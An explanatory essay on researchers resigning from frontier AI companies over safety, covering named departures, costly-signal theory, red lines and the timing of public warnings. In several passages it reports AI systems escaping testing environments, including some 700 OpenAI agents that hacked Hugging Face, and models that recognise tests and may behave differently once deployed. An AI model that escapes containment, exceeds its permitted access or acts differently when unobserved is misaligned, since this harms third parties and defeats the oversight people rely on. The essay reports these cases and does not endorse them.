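# When to resign from an AI company over safety, and whether to set red lines in advance

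## What does an insider have to decide, and who has faced the choice?

A safety-motivated resignation means leaving an AI company mainly over the dangers of its technology or how the company handles them. Most known cases come from OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), and Google DeepMind (Google's AI research arm). People in the field call these firms frontier AI companies because they train the most capable general-purpose models. Meta and xAI compete at or near the same level.

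Some people who build these models think the work could end in catastrophe, which for several of them means human extinction. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that some AI developers believe the technology could threaten human life by the end of the decade (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Days later, a former Google DeepMind employee gave a similar warning and added that time to avoid the outcome could be running out (Daily Maverick, 2026, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’*). Vie McCoy, who left OpenAI in December 2026, fears a different outcome, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but no longer govern themselves. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) quotes McCoy's shorthand for this, "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)", where p(doom)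 is insiders' slang for the probability of catastrophe.

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework for handling dangerous capabilities, objected that the company releases a system, sees what goes wrong and only then strengthens the safeguards. He said capabilities are meanwhile advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment, or how to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* also reports OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

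The most concrete evidence for these worries is an incident in July 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* recounts that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI therefore lost control of its own systems, and another company was harmed. The harm fell far short of extinction, and Huamani notes that sceptics suspect talk of extinction helps to make the products seem all-powerful.

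Many of those who left knew about the danger when they took the job, and some took it for that reason. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes Anthropic's founding premise that the world is better off if the people developing very powerful AI understand its risks and will accept real costs to avoid them. Someone who joined on that premise leaves when they stop believing that their being there helps. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) finds the same pattern in New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of the three companies. They had accepted the risk from the start but lost trust in the companies and the people who run them.

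### Leaving, timing and speaking

An insider considering resigning over safety has to decide whether to leave, when to leave, and whether and when to say why. An argument that settles one of these questions may leave the others open. For example, a researcher who thinks her daily work speeds up a dangerous race has a reason to stop today, but not necessarily a reason to write to a newspaper today. She might do better to wait until a law is under debate or an incident is in the news.

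People have combined the three in different ways. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and gave her reasons in the same New York Times essay, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports. Zarkesh quit Anthropic around the end of August 2026 and published the reasons in late November, after hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026, according to Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, and announced it in July. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, told his colleagues in an internal message that the company was turning his team into a propaganda arm, then left without a public statement. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, counts him among those who leave quietly.

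An insider who resigns loses access to unreleased models, internal incident reports and plans, and has no further say in how the company tests or releases anything. They also can no longer use the threat of resigning as leverage. Little of this can be regained, because a company is unlikely to rehire someone who has denounced it.

In return, someone who resigns gets their time back, stops contributing to work they think harmful, and can usually speak more freely, though how freely depends on their contract. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. The practice became public only because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and took the details to the news site Vox. Leaving can also change a person's judgement. Zarkesh had doubts about Anthropic while working there, but recognised the full extent of the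 motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants) behind staying only after leaving. Resigning doesn't always end a person's financial interest, because they may still hold shares in the company they now criticise.

Short of resigning, an insider can object internally, ask to move off a particular project, sign a petition or open letter, criticise the company publicly while still employed, or take evidence to a regulator or another whistleblower channel. People often try several of these first. Turner, for example, rallied more than 250 colleagues behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative proposal before he left, NDTV reports. By October 2026, enough researchers were pressing their employers from within that *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described a rebellion led by elite staff.

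An insider who plans to stay, speak up and resign later may be dismissed first. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, a few weeks after they spoke up on social media in support of Coxon, according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) îndepărtează trei cercetători acuzaţi că au transmis informaţii sensibile*. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, some of which went to an outside evaluation group. The public facts don't establish whether their criticism played any part.

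### Lines, breaches and drift

An example from a kitchen makes the terms for the rest of the subject easier to understand. A cook starts work at a restaurant whose menu promises fish no more than two days old.

A **red line** is a condition, set in advance, under which a person will leave. For example, a cook might decide before the first shift to quit if the kitchen ever serves old fish. A **yellow line** is a condition, set in advance, under which a person will seriously reconsider staying. For the cook, this might be the owner no longer dating the boxes. Neither line is much use unless the cook can tell when it has been crossed. A **tripwire** is an observable event, chosen in advance, that shows a red or yellow line has been crossed, such as a three-day-old delivery slip on a box still in use.

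Suppose a restaurant's menu promises fresh fish, and one Friday the owner serves fish that the delivery slip shows is four days old. This is a **clear breach**, which is a specific, datable act by the company that breaks a commitment and that outsiders can recognise as such. Here, any customer can compare the slip with the menu. A red line doesn't have to be a clear breach. The cook might have decided in advance to leave if the owner started buying from a certain trawler, even though the menu promises nothing about trawlers. If the cook quits and tells the customers why, that is a **public resignation**, a departure whose reasons the person states openly. If the cook leaves without giving reasons, it is a quiet exit.

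Now suppose there is no such Friday. One week the cook serves fish a few hours past its limit, a month later half a day past, and by summer the cook is serving four-day-old fish without a thought and can't say when the standard changed. This is **drift**, a gradual change in what a person accepts that the person never decided to make. A cook who reads up on refrigeration and concludes that four days is safe has also changed standards, but through a decision that someone else can question.

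### Public departures since 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). A month later, so did Jan Leike, who co-led the company's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He said OpenAI had prioritized "shiny products" over safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Steven Adler also left the company (Fortune, 2025).

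The cases came much faster in 2026. They include Caitlin Kalinowski's exit from OpenAI, which Gizmodo covered, and those of two Google DeepMind researchers, both covered in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026). By October, Robinson was conceding in his own resignation essay that the gesture had become "something of a cliché" (quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

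| Made public | Person | Company | Stated reason | Specific breach named? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Google | To speak freely about AI's dangers | No | New York Times |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Lost trust that the company would act responsibly | No | Fortune |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Safety came second to products | No | Goldman and Kahn |
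| January 2025 | Steven Adler | OpenAI | AI labs are taking a risky gamble | No | Fortune |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | World "in peril"; pressure to set values aside | No | Landymore |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Advertising plans; manipulation of users | A policy, not a broken promise | Entrepreneur |
| 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI | Pentagon deal | A specific deal | Gizmodo |
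| July 2026 | Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | Pentagon deal without binding limits | A specific deal | NDTV |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Companies put racing before safety | No | Huamani |
| September 2026 | Bilal Chughtai, Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | Progress may be outpacing safety research | No | Kanchwala |
| October 2026 | David Robinson | OpenAI | Launch pace; trial-and-error culture | No | The Indian Express |
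| November 2026 | Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic | Doubts that Anthropic makes the world better off | Withdrawn commitment to pause, among other things | Zarkesh |
| December 2026 | Vie McCoy | OpenAI | Permanent human disempowerment | No | The Intellectualist |

Going by press accounts and their own statements, ten of these fourteen people pointed to no particular act by their employer. They objected to the company's direction, its culture or the AI race. The other four named a specific event, but none of the four cases is a clear breach of a commitment. Google says it still opposes the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replies that this commitment isn't binding, so they disagree about what the promise was worth as well as whether Google kept it. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its policy rather than breaking it while it was in force. An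 insider who waits for a breach that every outsider will recognise may be waiting for something rare.

Leike's case is a partial exception. OpenAI had promised his team 20 percent of its computing power, and Fortune later reported that the team never got it. A numerical promise like this is about as easy to check as commitments in this field get, but Leike's resignation announcement became known for its complaint about "shiny products" instead.

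The table doesn't show how common such departures are, because it leaves out people who left quietly. Fortune listed eight more OpenAI researchers who left in 2024, but the list doesn't show why they left. The reasons in the table are also the ones people chose to publish. Landymore remarks that these announcements often exonerate the person leaving or advertise their next venture. Motives can be mixed. McCoy said the response to a conference on humans and AI developing together prompted the move, according to Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा*, and now works on that project full-time. Having a new project doesn't make someone's fear insincere, but it does make it harder to tell why they left when they did.

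### Why a year is a long time

If an employee with doubts waits another year to decide, a frontier AI company will probably have changed much more than most employers would. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, or one every three and a half months. At that rate, OpenAI would launch three or four more models during a year's wait, and its rivals keep a similar pace. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a single weekly issue, *AI #195*.

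Not every launch is a big advance. Two weeks later Zvi, in *AI #197*, judged OpenAI's newest model to be smarter than its predecessor but in many ways less useful. Still, the people in charge expect the gains to add up quickly. NDTV reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AI to match or surpass human intelligence within two to three years, down from his earlier estimate of three to five. He could easily be wrong, and he has a product to sell. But for an insider who believes him, waiting another year would use up a third to a half of the time left to influence how that system is built. That year would also bring several more launches, which would provide much better evidence about whether the company can be trusted.

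## Can a public resignation be used only once?

With three or four new models arriving each year, a worried researcher may find a new reason to resign every few months. One argument against resigning over the first one is that a public resignation works only once. The strongest version of this argument is that reporters and politicians listen to someone who resigns because that person knows the company from inside and has just given something up. A person can do this only once in each job, and afterwards becomes one more outside critic, whose knowledge is getting old and whom the company can ignore. On this view, anyone who resigns over a general unease can't resign in protest if the company later does something indefensible.

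Benjamin Wittes made a similar argument about US officials serving under Donald Trump. According to *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark 2021), which reviews commentators' advice to those officials, Wittes thought it a mistake to resign in anticipation of abuses, because a resignation over a specific abuse would do more to turn the public against it. He doesn't say that an official can resign effectively only once, but his advice makes most sense if that is roughly true, since an official who could do so repeatedly would have no reason to wait.

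The economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (complaining from within it) gives the claim some theoretical support. *The Burdens of Devotion*, an essay that summarises his ideas, points out that people who use voice can still exit later. People who exit have usually lost their voice, because the organisation no longer cares what they think. This describes what happens inside the company well, but someone who resigns publicly is also speaking to legislators, journalists and the researchers who are still there, and they may go on listening.

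### What leaving uses up

A current employee's word may carry more weight than a former employee's. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he said (Fortune, 2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. Nobody could dismiss Hubinger as a disgruntled former employee or as out of touch with the research. Anyone who resigns can no longer support a colleague's claims as a current employee.

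Inside knowledge fades more slowly. A former researcher's technical knowledge is out of date after a year of new launches, but what they know about how the leadership makes decisions may stay accurate for longer.

A threat to resign can be very effective when the right person makes it. In 1986 the Reagan administration announced lie detector tests for all officials with access to highly classified information. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, told reporters he would leave the minute the government told him it didn't trust him. The White House quickly backed down, according to Brown University. Shultz kept his job and could still make the same threat again.

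A threat to resign can also lose force when it is repeated. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, quotes President Truman's account of Harold Ickes, a cabinet member notorious for "resigning" under Roosevelt whenever he failed to get his way. Truman had reasons to belittle Ickes, who had by then resigned from Truman's cabinet in public protest. Still, a president would understandably stop taking such offers seriously.

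Most AI researchers have much less leverage than a Secretary of State. Clark finds that the power of acting together is clearest when several powerful officials threaten to resign at once. A single researcher the company can replace has little leverage to lose, so this part of the once-only argument applies mainly to senior people and to groups.

### Why anyone believes a resignation

People can talk about danger without giving up much, and some sceptics suspect that such talk is marketing. A resignation can answer that suspicion by being a **costly signal**, an act that people believe because someone without the conviction would not make the sacrifice.

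The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Spence asked how employers can tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. In his simplest example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 but costs the more productive worker only 0.5, because she finds studying easier.

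Now suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education raises either worker's wage by 1. It costs the more productive worker 0.75, so only that worker gets it, because it costs the less productive worker 1.5. The employers' rule then sorts applicants correctly, even if the education teaches them nothing useful.

A resignation can sort people in a similar way. Suppose quitting publicly brings any researcher attention and job offers worth 2, but forfeits pay and equity worth 4. A researcher who isn't really worried would lose 2 by quitting, so they stay. A researcher who believes the work could kill people would also escape the distress of continuing with it. If that relief is worth 5, they gain 7 and lose 4, so they leave. An audience that knows these numbers can infer that the person who left was worried.

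More generally, call the public rewards of leaving *b*, the price *c*, and the relief that only a convinced person feels *m*. The resignation separates the convinced from the unconvinced when

*b* < *c* < *b* + *m*.

If insiders would give up less than *b* by resigning, both convinced and unconvinced insiders would resign, so the audience learns nothing about conviction from a resignation. If they would give up more than *b* + *m*, even the convinced stay, so silence doesn't prove that an insider is content.

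After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, several cabinet secretaries and senior officials resigned in protest, as The Bulwark's *Precedents for This Week's Cabinet Exodus* describes. The administration had less than two weeks left, so they gave up little by resigning. Some of them may have been appalled, but an official who cared only about their own reputation could have made the same choice.

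Coxon more clearly gave up money by resigning. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees there need six months for their equity to vest, or become theirs to keep. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. People who wait can therefore send a weaker signal, because they have already received much of what they would have given up by leaving earlier. But they may be leaving a more senior job.

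Resigning at a large financial loss shows that a person is sincere. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used this reasoning against cynics who say that people raise alarms about AI only to profit from regulation. It asked why, if that were true, the senior half of OpenAI's safety team had quit within three months, giving up their salaries and risking their equity. This is a good reply to the charge of bad faith, but people also leave companies over lost trust or internal conflict, and OpenAI had been through a bitter fight over its chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November. Even people who resign because of a sincere belief may be mistaken.

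### Leaving and announcing are separate acts

William Saunders managed a small research team at OpenAI that studied what happens inside language models. He resigned on 15 February 2024 but disclosed it only in May, in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name William_S. The post listed his work and the date he left, but gave no reasons. When a reader asked why he had posted it, he replied "No comment." Readers suspected that a contract prevented him from saying more, and OpenAI was still using its lifelong non-disparagement agreements at the time. In June, four months after resigning, Saunders joined a public campaign by signing *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies.

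Others have delayed their criticism or the announcement itself. Jan Leike's first announcement was only the words "I resigned", as Fortune (2024) reported, and his criticism of OpenAI followed three days later. Steven Adler left OpenAI late in 2024 and announced it the following January, according to Fortune. Each month of delay in announcing a departure makes it less newsworthy and the person's knowledge less current.

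Former employees can also keep speaking for years. Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast more than two years after leaving OpenAI, and Nathan Lambert notes in his newsletter Interconnects that the episode came out on the same day as Coxon's resignation. Listeners who knew that Kokotajlo had risked his equity rather than sign OpenAI's agreement had as much reason to trust his sincerity in 2026 as in 2024.

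A person can resign from the same job only once, and the resignation is fresh news only when it happens. Afterwards they can keep repeating their reasons, adding detail, testifying and commenting on new events, as far as the agreements they signed allow. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement obligations after the dispute of May 2024, except where the obligations were mutual. Another AIWI page cites a claim that the agreements had bound more than 500 people, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release.

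### Can someone resign in protest a second time?

Someone who finds another job of similar standing could in principle resign from that one too. The best-known figures on this come from government. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck surveyed senior officials who resigned in the United States and Britain during the twentieth century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the person made "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" criticism between six months before leaving and two years after. Saunders's four-month gap would fit comfortably inside that window. Shapiro's review gives their main results:

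| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

In the United States, 11.8 percent of officials who resigned in protest returned to government in any role, compared with 35.8 percent of those who left quietly. An American official who protested could expect never to hold such a post again, so a public resignation was close to something they could use only once. In Britain, protesters were slightly more likely to return than those who left quietly. Weisband and Franck credit the British system, in which ministers who resign keep their seats in Parliament and therefore a political base.

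The American percentages rest on few people. Both figures for protesters would fit a group as small as 34, of whom one regained an equal post and four returned in any role. Shapiro also objects that the numbers can't show why someone never came back, since their party may have lost power or they may have had enough of government. Resigning in protest has also become more common since the book appeared. Clark counts more than a hundred principled resignations during Trump's first term. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, documented dozens more in his second term and called the level "without known precedent", as Common Dreams reported.

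AI companies look more like Britain in that a critic has somewhere else to go. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of criticising OpenAI, and Coxon had moved between the same two companies before he resigned. A researcher whom a competitor will hire can resign in protest again. But that researcher has also given up less, so by the logic of costly signals the audience has less reason to be impressed.

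### Why did one resignation reach so many more people?

If a resignation makes the news only once, the size of its audience at that moment matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the audiences for three departures on X. Leike's post of May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

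The three counts cover different lengths of time, and the messages also differed. Leike complained about his employer's priorities. Sharma's two-page, footnoted letter covered several interconnected crises besides AI, and he planned to study poetry (Tech Brew, 2026). He also had to compete for attention, because at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week. Coxon said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, which is a simpler and more frightening message. Still, differences in wording alone seem unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

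Coxon's post also drew a quicker response from politicians in both parties than any earlier warning had. Within about 48 hours, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. Lichtenberg also counts Senator Bernie Sanders's work on a bill to pause AI development as a response, though that work may have begun before the post.

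Most of these responses were statements, however, and the US government was moving the other way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Trump administration officials were resisting attempts to rein in AI development. The week before, they had won unanimous G20 support for guidelines favouring lighter regulation.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference in reach. One is that the public was ready to hear the warning. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, ChatGPT was a few months old and people were mostly amazed by it. In February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's letter, polls began to find majorities opposed to new data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. Opposing a data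 centre because of the electricity bill is very different from fearing extinction, but it gives people a reason to listen to critics of the industry. Lambert puts more weight on events in AI itself. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and thinks the attack on Hugging Face in July and OpenAI's impressive results in mathematics had dried the ground out.

The other explanation is an **availability cascade**, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. When people repeat a belief, others hear it more often and find it more plausible, so still more people repeat it. The belief can spread this way even if the evidence for it hasn't improved. In a related process, the information cascade, people adopt a view because many others seem to have reached it, when many of those others were copying too. Either kind of cascade can begin with something trivial, such as which large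 accounts shared a post in its first hour.

A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so Coxon's hundred million views don't make his claim more credible than Hinton's or Sharma's. They also don't show that his sacrifice impressed people, because the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported what he had given up.

The two explanations are compatible, since a cascade starts more easily among people who are already worried, and one case isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. If the public mood was the main cause, later resignations should also reach large audiences, but if it was chance, Coxon's numbers are little guide to how many people the next resignation will reach.

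According to Lambert, Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert still thinks that nobody, including Coxon, knew the news would spread so far. Someone planning a resignation can arrange newspaper coverage, make one clear claim and avoid a busy news week. But they can't know whether they will reach one million people or a hundred million, which weakens the advice to save a resignation for when it will have the greatest effect.

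Earlier resignations by other people don't seem to weaken the signal either. By Lichtenberg's count, Coxon's was at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023, and it spread the furthest. After the diplomat George Kenney publicly resigned from the US State Department, three colleagues also resigned, and their resignations shocked Washington as his had, according to The Intercept (2017).

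A large audience can also work against the aims of the person who resigned. A view count records how often a post appeared on a screen, but not whether it changed anyone's mind or in which direction. Lambert, who considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing but takes other AI risks seriously, calls the Coxon episode very bad for the field. He expects people who want faster AI development to dismiss all safety concerns as the delusions of "doomers".

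Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, which exposed the company's use of these agreements, and OpenAI dropped the practice. AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers and so has an interest in such stories, says his case also helped to shape legislation in several places. One example is SB 53 in California, which was the first state in the country to protect AI whistleblowers by law.

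## What is the case for leaving before a clear breach?

Kokotajlo's resignation had these effects even though he did not accuse OpenAI of a clear breach when he left. A commenter under William_S's post quoted Kokotajlo's explanation that he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. OpenAI had no such system in April 2024, so Kokotajlo resigned over what he expected the company to do once it had one.

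### Coxon's forecast and Sharma's letter

Jacob Coxon also resigned over a forecast. He is a mathematician who spent about three years, nearly all of them at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing a Wall Street Journal interview, says he moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He found the company's safety efforts sincere, but came to believe that no company could develop AGI responsibly unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

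He announced his resignation on 8 September, after only four months and two months before his Anthropic equity was due to vest. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that competition would make it do so: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He quit because of both this fear and his worry that models were becoming harder to monitor, since they can now recognise when somebody is testing them.

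He decided to leave because he felt he could no longer be part of the work, and then concluded that resigning could itself be useful, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. In his posts on X, he said that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had taken it in, but believed they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

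Three Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon's account and stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

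They were confirming what insiders believe about the danger, which doesn't mean they thought Coxon was right to leave. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the two men as answering the same question differently. Both had heard the argument that stopping would only hand the lead to somebody less careful, but only Hubinger decided it was a good enough reason to keep working at Anthropic.

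Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until February 2026, wrote in his resignation letter that he constantly felt pressure to set aside what matters most, but he didn't name anything the company had done. Gizmodo thought the letter hinted that Anthropic was falling short of its own image, but it has too little detail for readers to conclude much more. Kokotajlo and Coxon predicted how companies would behave, which other people can eventually check. Sharma's letter is harder to check because it mostly describes how the work and the state of the world felt to him.

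### A warning needs time to work

The simplest argument for leaving early is that people need time to act on a warning. Suppose governments need eighteen months to agree on a rule and put it into force, and the danger is two years away. The warning then has to come within six months. If the employee waits for a clear breach and it comes in month twelve, the rule takes effect six months too late, however convincing the breach is.

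Coxon thinks very little time is left. He told the news agency AFP that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027 (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). He told technically minded students at Stanford University in November that they had about a year to contribute at a frontier company. After that, he said, "it's all politics for all of us" (Grayson, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, 2026).

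Others who follow the field closely have similar fears. Zvi's *AI #194* reports that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now puts an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves, in 2027. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Both spoke after a report on how fast AI research was accelerating. Zvi shares some of their alarm but thinks people have revised their forecasts too far, and he advises readers to prepare for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

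The argument is only as good as these forecasts. If the danger is ten years away, an employee who leaves now gives up years of inside knowledge for a warning that could have waited. People who warn early also risk their credibility. Zvi expects opponents to declare everyone who worried about 2027 discredited if the year passes quietly, even those who called it only a possibility. Someone who resigns over a forecast can reduce this risk by stating a probability and a range of dates, as Hubinger did when he wrote of a chance above 10 percent within a decade.

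Someone who leaves before a breach can still time the resignation to outside events. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon wrote that warning shots such as the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies to limit their pace more viable. Such an incident can make people more willing to act on a resignation, even if the company the person left has broken no promise.

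Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. Coxon may have influenced when Amodei published or what he wrote, but the order of events isn't enough to show it. Neither Grayson's report nor The Standard's interview, both from two months later, links the essay to Coxon, and there are other explanations. Amodei and other Anthropic executives had already called on the industry to slow down several times before Coxon left, according to Reporter.gr. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly backed a slower pace two days before Coxon's post, and in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

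Coxon doesn't claim the change as a success. At Stanford he said the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees won't leave in large numbers. He also said he still felt he was "shouting into the wind".

### What can anyone do with a vague letter?

Even a timely warning may be too vague to use. Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, written the week Sharma resigned, doubted that anyone would stop dangerous AI by gesturing "vaguely at existential concerns on X before disappearing into the sunset". To open an investigation, a regulator needs to know which model was involved, what rule it may have broken and when. Sharma's letter included none of these details, and his plan to become "invisible" made him less likely to supply them later.

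Anthropic dropped one of its unilateral safety commitments later that month, according to The Next Web. If Sharma objected to that change, waiting a few weeks would have given him a public document to cite. He may not have known the change was coming, or may have known and been unable to say so.

An employee can, however, be specific without having seen a breach. Coxon made a factual claim about what the people building AI privately believe, and his colleagues publicly confirmed it almost at once. Newport found their replies more shocking than the resignation. A confirmed claim of this kind won't support a prosecution, because fearing one's own product isn't an offence. But legislators can write a law without an offence, and it matters to them that the head of alignment science at a leading company thinks the chance of extinction is above one in ten and has no plan for avoiding it.

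Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon failed to explain what anyone should do about the danger. This is a little unfair, because in one post Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He gave a fuller answer at Stanford two months later, when he proposed that governments let no more than 5 percent of AI computing power go to training new models and that an international agency enforce the limit by monitoring what chips are used for. People can debate a proposal like that, and officials can estimate its cost, but by November attention had already peaked. An insider who plans to resign over a forecast, without a breach to point to, has even more reason to have a proposal ready on the first day.

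### The breach may come too late to see

Waiting for a clear breach works only if one happens, somebody notices it, and there is still time to respond. Coxon's account gives reasons to doubt all three conditions.

One of his examples of cutting corners was skipping steps in the oversight process. If a team runs four checks on a model instead of six, nobody outside the company can see the difference, and most people inside may not either. Outsiders often learn about bigger steps only afterwards. Nolan reports that OpenAI told reporters on 8 September that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August. Waiting eleven days to tell them broke no promise.

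A company could also keep its safety promises and still release a dangerous system. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well in the tests and differently afterwards, so the company could run every test it had promised and publish honest results without finding the problem. An employee who planned to resign only over a broken promise would stay.

Coxon worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. He thinks it could compress decades of AI research into months. If he is right, an employee who sees the company lose control of this process would have very little time to resign, find a journalist and persuade a government. Kokotajlo's forecast about how OpenAI will behave around the time of AGI raises the same problem. The best evidence that the company would act irresponsibly is seeing it do so, and by then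 a resignation might not help.

Some serious failures do become public early enough for people to react. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems, and the harm was limited. But these were failures of control, and an insider waiting specifically for a broken commitment might not have counted them.

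Secrecy also gives people a reason to stay. If only insiders can see the decisive act, somebody who cares about it needs to be inside when it happens, and a person who resigned a year earlier won't be. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon said at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might even go back. Later that month he told AFP that he would ideally do safety research but didn't think there was enough time for it.

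How much the absence matters depends on the job. Someone who signs off on launches, or whose objection would delay one, gives up a great deal of influence by leaving early. A pretraining researcher four months into a job is less likely to be consulted, or even told. Hubinger, Marks and Benton, who share Coxon's fears and hold more relevant posts, stayed at the company. If everyone accepted this reply, the company would have nobody left who was both worried and in a position to object, so the reply can justify some people leaving early, but not the whole safety team.

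### The work continues in the meantime

An employee who waits for a clear breach keeps working in the meantime. Coxon's job was to help make models more capable, which he said brought the danger closer. If he had waited a year for a breach, he would have contributed another year of work to the race he wanted to stop.

The usual objection to leaving is that the company will hire a replacement who will probably worry less about safety, so the work will get done anyway and the company will have lost a critic. Suppose a researcher's work brings the next model forward by ten days, and a replacement's would bring it forward by eight. Leaving would then delay the model by two days, plus any time lost while the post is empty, rather than the ten days the researcher may feel responsible for.

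The objection is more serious for safety staff. Two pretraining researchers with opposite views on extinction may write much the same code, so it matters less if the replacement is less worried. But Sharma ran a team that worked to prevent misuse and other harm. If his successor cares less about that, or is slower to object, his departure could have made Anthropic's models more dangerous. Someone in his position therefore needs a better reason to leave early than someone in Coxon's.

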